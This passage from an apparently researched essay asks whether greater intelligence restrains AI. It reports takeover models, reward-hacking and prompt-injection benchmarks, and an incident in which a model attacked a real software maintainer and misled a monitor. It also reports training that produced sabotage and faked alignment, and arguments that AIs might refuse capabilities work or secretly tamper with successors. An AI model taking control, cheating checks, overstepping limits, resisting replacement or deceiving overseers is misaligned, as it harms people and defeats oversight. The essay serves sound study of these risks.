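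In the model, a victorious AI also gets a fixed payoff of 5,000, though it could use what it had seized to keep producing more. The relevant comparison is between what the AI could achieve with people and without them. Even when trade would benefit the AI most, an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking than by waiting. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and hope that legal rights for AIs would help by signalling that people intended to cooperate.

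### Whether an AI would go on needing people

An AI might trade with people even if it were better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her, even though Betty is slower. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing the return. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

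Whether self-interest would restrain an AI depends heavily on what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage explains why an AI would do better to trade with people than to have nothing to do with them, but it doesn't show that their work is worth more to the AI than the electricity and land they use.

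There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings may not apply to AI, because they come from conflicts between people with much the same needs, while an AI might need different things from humans and be able to copy itself quickly.

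### How long this kind of restraint would last

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war between AI and humans would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War would then be worth 40% to each, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. If we raise the AI's chance of winning to 95%, war would be worth 76% to the AI and 4% to people. A deal would still be possible, but people could keep no more than 24%. If the AI could win for certain without destroying anything, people would have nothing to offer it.

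Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI could become too powerful to have any reason to cooperate, but they think it would have to be extremely powerful, able to win so quickly and with so few losses that people couldn't destroy the things it wanted. They also admit that the rights they propose could help an AI become that powerful. It could trade peacefully, grow rich, buy computing power, and attack once it no longer needed anyone. If people saw this coming, they would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it, but trade may also make the AI strong enough to win.

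Several of their suggestions would keep the threshold high or the AI's chances low:

- The law could forbid AIs to improve or copy themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons and political influence. (Salib argues separately that AIs may have reasons of their own not to improve themselves.)
- People could build an off switch. It needn't be perfect, since even an unreliable one lowers the chance that an attack succeeds.
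- People could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which would make control worth less to it.

All of these have to be maintained. If control becomes more valuable, cooperation has to become more valuable too, and if the AI gets better at fighting, people's defences have to improve as well. Bostrom warned in 2012 against relying on this kind of cooperation. In his example, an AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might treat people well while that helped, but its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

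The most lasting change is in the last row of the table, where the AI itself counts harm to people as a loss. Such an AI doesn't attack even when it is certain to win. But giving an AI that motive is alignment, and self-interest was supposed to restrain the AI without it.

### Why taking control could serve many goals

The opposing argument also starts from self-interest. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Humans could get in the way of any of these, and they are made of matter that an AI could use for something else. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing such instrumental reasons, so an AI intelligent enough to see the benefits of trade would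 also see the benefits of taking what it wants.

Even a modest goal could lead an AI to want more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and could then keep acquiring resources to check that there really are 32. He adds that it would do so only if it didn't have to give up anything it valued. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure it has succeeded. Its expected score if it cooperates is then 99.9 out of 100, so it would attack people only if it were more than 99.9% sure of winning. A modest goal is therefore fairly safe as long as people can fight back at all. But an AI that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible always has more to gain.

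Bostrom makes an exception for agents that compete with others of similar power, since they may lose more than they gain by expanding. He says nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals would affect a superintelligence's reasons for acting.

### What the critics have proved

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the idea that nearly every agent would want power. According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence* shows that very few instrumental goals are convergent if one assumes little about what an AI wants. Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also objects to defining power as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, because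 that makes power useful by definition and the claim that agents would want it uninteresting. These results don't settle what an AI with a particular goal would do, but they imply that anyone who predicts dangerous power-seeking has to say more about the AI's motives.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney defines power, independently of the agent's goals, as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes or of probabilities of outcomes. The agents in the model always choose what is best on average by their own ranking, and they expect that ranking to stay the same. They face a finite number of choices and outcomes, and their goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

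For example, one path might lead only to outcome A, while another lets the agent choose between A and B. An agent that prefers B takes the path with the choice. An agent that prefers A finds both paths equally good and picks one at random, with even odds. If the agent is equally likely to prefer A or B, and never values them equally, it takes the path with the choice, which gives it more power, three times out of four.

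Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose one path over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the path widens the range of possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk to do so. Survival usually fits this description, because an AI that survives could do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed.

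Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one path, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. On another path, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

- An easily pleased agent rates three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Ruling out the bad one is worth 1, and boosting a good one is worth only 5/6.
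- An agent that is hard to please rates one outcome at 1 and three at 0. Ruling out a bad one is worth 1/3, and boosting the good one is worth 1/2.

An agent's goals determine which path gives it more useful power. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

This matters less if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents in the model would want such power, unless they would lose a lot by trying to get it or already had very good prospects without it. These exceptions match the earlier example, where cooperation is so valuable that an attempt is worthwhile only if it is very likely to succeed. But the result may predict little in a world of many competing powers.

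Tarsney's proofs don't show that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and developers are trying hard to make sure they don't. An AI might also dislike power-seeking in itself. And one agent can have power without taking it from another. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever topping anyone suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. Tarsney expects conflict over power when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the details to later work.

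David Thorstad makes a broader criticism. Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish this last claim, the one that matters for catastrophe.

One of those arguments relies on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem concerns an agent that collects rewards as it moves between situations. Across all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the situations, a move that keeps more options open is best at least as often as one that keeps fewer. Being shut down keeps an agent in one situation permanently, so avoiding it is best under most arrangements.

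Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture a link between them. The theorem would also have an odd consequence if developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that an agent could never leave. If Dreamland were big enough, the theorem would imply that agents tend to go there. So either developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do.

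Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal what goals an AI is likely to have. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers on paper doesn't mean the person could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Training doesn't pick an AI's values at random either. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but how reassuring it is depends on how well training works. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of what a far more capable one would do if it had something to gain.

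Thorstad uses a personal example to show that something's usefulness isn't enough to make an agent pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Someone who cared only about money would rob it. If an AI could take control with little risk, whether it held back would likewise depend on what else it cared about.

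## What present AI systems show

Researchers can look for signs that intelligence leads to restraint by putting models in situations where breaking a rule would give them an advantage and counting how often they break it. Comparisons between models are hard to interpret, though, because the most capable models also tend to get the most safety training, which is meant to make them behave well.

### Cheating and capability

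In early December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of tests that it runs independently of the developers. One test measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% of the time. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

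Capability may explain part of this spread. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, took the top seven places. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download, did badly, and such models are generally some months behind the strongest. But Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, did no better than Opus 5.5, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that four OpenAI models ranked above both. The ranking seems to follow the developer at least as closely as capability.

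Gray Swan traces much of the cheating to training. A model that is rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work, and a more intelligent model may find more ways to do so. Even a model with the best score could still cheat often. An agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps) that cheated at 0.8% of its opportunities and had 100 of them in a day would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day.

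The tracker also measures how easily an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google did best on this measure. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised two of its Gemini 4 models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A developer can evidently be ahead on one kind of safety and behind on another, which is hard to explain if both come from general intelligence.

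The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked at whether more capable models cheat more or less. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five OpenAI and Anthropic models doing hacking exercises with fixed rules. A separate AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged anything that broke the rules. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, and there was no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Five models are too few to rule out a modest trend, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

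AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some had considered whether an action would be cheating and then taken it anyway.

### Model size, moral judgements and mistakes

There is better evidence that larger models *judge* more as people do. Kazuhiro Takemoto tested this in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), using dilemmas in which a driverless car has to hit one group or another. Millions of people had already answered such dilemmas online. Takemoto put them to 75 versions of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and measured how far each model's preferences lay from the human average. The distance D shrank with the model's size S according to

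D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human average, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, and models that reason at length before answering came closer still.

A model can agree with the average person about whom a car should hit and still be wrong, and its agreement is little evidence of how it would act when it has something to gain. Most of the models had also been trained to give answers people find acceptable. In an earlier study of 52 models, Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger open models agreed more with human judgements, but newer versions of a model did not consistently agree more than older ones.

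Capability may also change the *kind* of mistake a model makes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is being wrong in the same way every time, and variance, which is being wrong in different ways on different attempts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 units. A model that always recommends 13 has a bias of 3, no variance and a mean squared error of 9. A second model that recommends 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 9. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

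The study found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. The effect of size depended on the task, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. In a simplified experiment with small networks, variance made up a larger share of the error as the networks grew. If this pattern continues, failures of very capable AIs might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

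If more capable models fail more incoherently, that would count against the paperclip maximizer as a forecast. It wouldn't show whether those models behave better or worse, because incoherence is the share of error due to variance, which can rise while total error falls. For example, if bias² drops from 9 to 1 and variance drops from 9 to 4, total error falls from 18 to 5 while the incoherent share rises from 50% to 80%. The harm an inconsistent model could do depends on what it controls. If it ran a waterworks, it could poison a town even if it had no goal of harming anyone.

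### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model available only to selected organizations, a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

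During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They returned to the point just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. Each edit added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, ranging from 0 to 16 edits. In some trials the model continued its task while another program imitated the internet, so that nobody could get hurt. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

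With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials. Because the prohibition usually stopped it and information that the attack would hurt a real person never had, its behavior looks more like obedience than concern for the maintainer.

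This resembles the amoralist, who can explain why stealing is wrong and steals anyway. Another possible explanation is that a model working on a long task may not consider harm unless someone asks about it. In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, the share of runs with an attack that included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from only 11% to 57% across models. Someone who expects intelligence to bring restraint could argue that a smarter model would apply its moral knowledge to its own actions.

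When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared, including less capable Anthropic models, and all of these arguments supported the conclusion that the attack was acceptable, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favours models whose conclusions help them finish their tasks.

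Anthropic found much the same in a September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5. It showed individual pieces of evidence from that incident, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the task. Mythos 5's original reasoning was also convincing enough to mislead an AI monitor meant to catch such behaviour. A more intelligent model might recognize harm more reliably, but it might also be better at convincing itself and others that there is none.

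Some evidence points the other way. In that incident, making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, but unambiguous evidence made it stop. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. The replays also have a weakness that better editing can't remove, which is that models were right when they described their targets as simulated.

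### Newer and older models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the replays on other models. When asked directly, all seven models in the main comparison said that attacking would cause harm, but six frequently attacked anyway. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and what they did was clear in only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

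To see whether the July attack was a fluke, the researchers then put eight models through 100 different simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to carry out the final stage of a similar attack on an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Tried to complete an attack | Main reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
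| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
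| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Up to a point, more capable models did worse. The rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Weaker models may have done better partly because they couldn't find a way to attack, so GPT-5.5's 0% rate is poor evidence of restraint.

Anthropic's later models did not follow the pattern. Opus 5 attempted an attack in 1% of runs, although Anthropic rates it about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attempted one in 0.3% of runs. In Anthropic's broader audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic also replayed the July incident, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub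 project in test*).

If models of similar ability behave so differently, something other than ability must be responsible. Better safety training is the obvious candidate, but some models may behave well only because they suspect a test. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

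More intelligence could make a model look better behaved by helping it recognize tests. Behavior outside tests would be more informative, but researchers see less of it and can't easily reproduce it. Anthropic (2026) mentions a case in which a human maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's software contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into reconsidering.

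Anthropic found a smaller improvement in its other tests. In a simulated task that no model could solve within the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also reports that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the exercises had not covered. This result is stronger evidence about causes than a comparison between finished models, because the researchers deliberately changed the training.

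### Changing conduct without changing ability

The clearest evidence that an AI model's ability does not determine its conduct comes from experiments that train an existing model a little further. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

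In a comparison experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the model didn't learn to give the misaligned answers. So the misalignment came from what writing insecure code without warning implied about the assistant, not from the code itself. It is also implausible that 6,000 programming exchanges erased GPT-4o's understanding of why slavery is wrong, so the model's behavior changed even though it kept almost everything it had learned about the world.

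Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and over 99% were still coherent. The effect appeared in models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the larger models' greater ability didn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. A small amount of training can evidently make a model more or less aligned while its ability stays the same.

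Ordinary rewards can have a similar effect. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it on real tasks where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, its training score rose, and other kinds of misconduct increased sharply at the same point. When Anthropic asked it to work on a safety research project, it sabotaged the code in 12% of trials. In half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its reasoning suggested that it was only pretending to be aligned.

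In one respect, these results fit Railton's suggestion that ethical and general learning share a root. A lesson about conduct in one area spread to others, though a bad lesson did too.

Good behaviour learned in one setting can also carry over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes several kinds of alignment training tried on older Claude models. One test put the models in fictional dilemmas where they could misbehave. Training directly on similar cases improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the models' behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model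 should act and why.

Teaching a model to reason about ethics changed what it did, which may encourage people who hope that moral understanding brings good conduct. But the models had already learned a great deal about ethics from earlier training, and that hadn't been enough. Connecting this knowledge with their behaviour took further training on material that Anthropic chose, and a developer with other aims could choose other material.

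Such training also doesn't work reliably. Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026 about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training, for example, may have carried over well to direct questions about harm but less well to long, difficult tasks.

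### Reasoning and cooperation

Researchers can also look for an effect of intelligence by letting a model think for longer. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado did this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), with games that economists use to study cooperation. In one game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a shared pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the players.

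If all four players contribute their 100 points, each ends up with 200. If one player keeps the 100 points while the others contribute, the pool of 300 doubles to 600 and each player receives 150, so the player who contributed nothing ends up with 250. Contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, so each player does better by keeping them, even though this lowers the group's total.

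GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length first, contributed 20% of the time. The two models were trained differently, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. But when Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reason through a few steps before choosing, its cooperation fell by about half. The instruction to reason must have caused this drop, because the model and its safety training were the same.

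Reasoning models in mixed groups also earned more than their partners but reduced the whole group's earnings, because the others stopped contributing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a repeated game in which players could pay to reward or punish each other. OpenAI's o1 models tended to take advantage of the other players, while some models without a reasoning stage cooperated well.

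Keeping one's points in a game is a very mild harm, and textbook game theory recommends it when there is only one round. Reasoning may lead a model to identify the game as a well-known one and give the textbook answer. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Still, if thinking harder reliably made an agent kinder, one would expect reasoning to make these models more generous, not less. The result also contrasts with Takemoto's finding that reasoning brought models closer to human moral judgements. Reasoning can apparently help a model give answers that people consider right while making it less generous.

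### An experiment that would separate intelligence from training

Companies that can afford the most computing power can also afford the most safety researchers, and they have more to lose if a model misbehaves. Capability and good conduct would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. To remove this confounder, researchers need to vary intelligence and safety training separately.

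A developer could train a small and a large model on the same text, then make two versions of each. All four versions would learn to follow instructions and use a computer, but only one version of each model would also get safety training, with the same amount for both sizes. Researchers would then measure how often each version did serious harm when harm would help it achieve its goal. The table gives invented results for three possibilities.

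| What is true | Small, no safety training | Large, no safety training | Small, with safety training | Large, with safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings restraint by itself | 40% | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Only safety training brings restraint | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Intelligence helps safety training work | 40% | 40% | 20% | 5% |

In today's comparisons, the small model has often had much less safety training than the large one. In the table, the harm rate would then fall from 40% to between 5% and 10% in every row, so the drop wouldn't show which possibility is correct. The most informative number is the harm rate for the large model without safety training, which is below 40% only if intelligence brings restraint by itself.

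The third possibility is that a more intelligent model might better understand what its trainers wanted and apply it more widely. Intelligence would then matter a great deal once someone had taught the model the right lessons. It would also matter who taught it, because a more intelligent model might learn cruelty just as thoroughly. Researchers could check this by adding a third version of each model, trained on a small amount of bad conduct as in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. If intelligence protected a model's values, the large model would be harder to corrupt.

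Several things could distort the experiment's results. A small model might do little harm because it didn't know how, so researchers would have to choose harms that every version could carry out. The large model might recognize the tests, so the situations would have to look like ordinary work. Models could learn to cheat from rewards for finishing tasks, so those rewards would have to be the same for every version. All the versions would also have learned from human writing, which is full of moral advice. If the large model behaved better, it might only be imitating decent people more accurately, which a model trained on something else would not do. Repeating the experiment with much of the moral advice removed from the training text would help show whether the restraint came from intelligence or from that advice.

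## Whether intelligent agents would avoid building what could destroy them

Greater intelligence might make AIs and people more careful about what they build, even if it doesn't make them kinder. An agent's successor is a more capable AI system that the agent, human or artificial, builds or turns itself into. A successor that the agent can't align is a threat to the agent. According to this argument, an intelligent agent will see the threat and won't build the successor.

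If people avoid building what could destroy them, AI companies will stop before they make anything that could kill them. If only AIs avoid it, people might still be safe, because at some point the AIs doing the research would refuse to continue. In both cases, the argument is about a single maker that is free to decide whether the successor will exist. Today's AI models don't have that freedom, and no company can decide what its rivals build.

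### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Many accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes this view and adds that an AI would fix only what it considered a flaw.

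In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) accepts the usual premises about AI risk, which are that alignment is hard, that a capable system can have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to seek resources. Salib applies these premises to the AI's own situation and concludes that a more capable AI with a different goal would be as dangerous to a paperclip maximizer as the paperclip maximizer would be to people.

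Salib sees two problems with an AI trying to protect itself by copying its own goal into its successor. One is that the successor may compete with it. Developers usually reward a system for what it does itself, so an AI may want to make paperclips *itself*, and a successor with the same goal would want the metal for its own paperclips.

The other problem is that training doesn't reliably produce the goal the trainer rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys. In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is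 faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the project would have failed by the first AI's standards, because it valued bending metal.

An AI that retrained itself instead of building a separate system would run the same risk. In a shorter version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, Salib points out that an AI whose goals changed during retraining wouldn't want to change them back, because it would have new goals to protect.

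### Three abilities and the order in which they arrive

According to Salib, what an AI does depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk, and aligning its successor. An AI could acquire them in any of six orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
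| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects easier abilities to arrive first, so AIs would probably see the risk of improving themselves before they could do it, and learn to align their successors last. Seeing the risk is easy, because an AI only has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also has to do machine learning research at the highest level. Alignment is probably harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable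 and aligned. If so, AIs would stop improving themselves at roughly human level, and people would have a fair chance of solving alignment before AIs did.

Salib also argues that the dangerous orders would be likely only in a world that was safer for other reasons. For example, if aligning AI were easier than improving it, people should be able to align it soon, since they can already improve it. This argument assumes that a problem is about equally hard for people and AIs. But an AI might find it easier than people do to align a successor, since it could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself. It could then improve itself safely by its own standards while people were still unable to align it.

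Even if every AI wanted to stop AI development, AIs might still race each other as companies do. Salib thinks they could coordinate better than people because they might let each other inspect their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first. They might also hold back human researchers by secretly corrupting data or adding bugs, but human safety would then depend on AIs sabotaging their makers' work.

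There is already some evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to be doing hacking tests in isolation. The agents communicated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But they were breaking limits that people had set, so the incident doesn't show that AIs would coordinate to avoid building something that could destroy them.

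### The case for refusing, and ways around it

David Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* addresses part of its argument to AIs themselves. Manheim points out that "self-improvement" is a misleading name for what AI models do at a company. A model that helps build the next one is training its own replacement, and the company will probably discard the older model afterwards. The company will also try to give the replacement whatever goals suit its own interests, so the older model has little reason to expect its goals to survive. Even an AI that didn't mind humans losing control might regret the result, because uncontrolled competition could be almost as bad for AIs as for people.

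An AI doesn't have to be well disposed toward people to reason this way. Even an AI with a goal that is terrible for people loses if a more powerful AI with a different goal takes over, so people who want a pause might find allies among misaligned AIs. A reader of Manheim's essay reports a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the resulting superintelligence. People usually play all the parts in such exercises, so this mainly shows that the reasoning occurs to people. In another exercise, the American AI refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, so refusing can be a way to gain power as well as a form of caution.

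An AI might also avoid the dilemma by choosing improvements that don't change its goals, such as running on faster chips. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe for the AI, but suspects that thinking much faster could change its priorities too. Another reader of Manheim's essay expects that an AI as good as the best human researchers could fairly easily become more capable while keeping its values, perhaps by choosing what to learn next and making small changes that it can check.

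Small changes can add up, though. If each version of an AI kept 95% of what the previous one valued, the twentieth successor would keep only about 36% of the original's values (0.95^20). *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows in a mathematical model that an agent that is imperfect at choosing the best action can drift from its original goal exponentially fast as it modifies itself, whereas an agent that only lacks information doesn't.

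Simple goals may be easier to pass on. An AI could more easily test whether its successor wanted to calculate digits of pi than whether it loved wild places in the right way. Current training methods might fail to produce even a simple goal correctly, but an AI might invent better methods. The first AIs able to improve themselves safely would then be those with the simplest goals, which probably don't include human well-being.

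The most serious objection is that refusing may gain an AI nothing. Suppose a model cares only about whether the next model shares its goal, and scores that outcome 100 and any other 0. If it refuses to help, its company retrains it or uses another model, and the next model almost certainly has a different goal. If it helps, it might have a 30% chance of secretly passing on its goal, for an expected score of 30. A model that expects to be replaced anyway therefore does better by helping dishonestly than by refusing. Salib's argument works for an AI that can prevent its successor from existing, but a weaker AI has a reason to tamper with its successor instead.

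Manheim concedes much of this. A company can punish refusals and keep retraining a model until it stops refusing. AIs may also face the same race as people, since each may reason that if it holds back, some other company's AI will go ahead. If nine AIs hold back because they care about their goals, a tenth that doesn't care will still build the successor.

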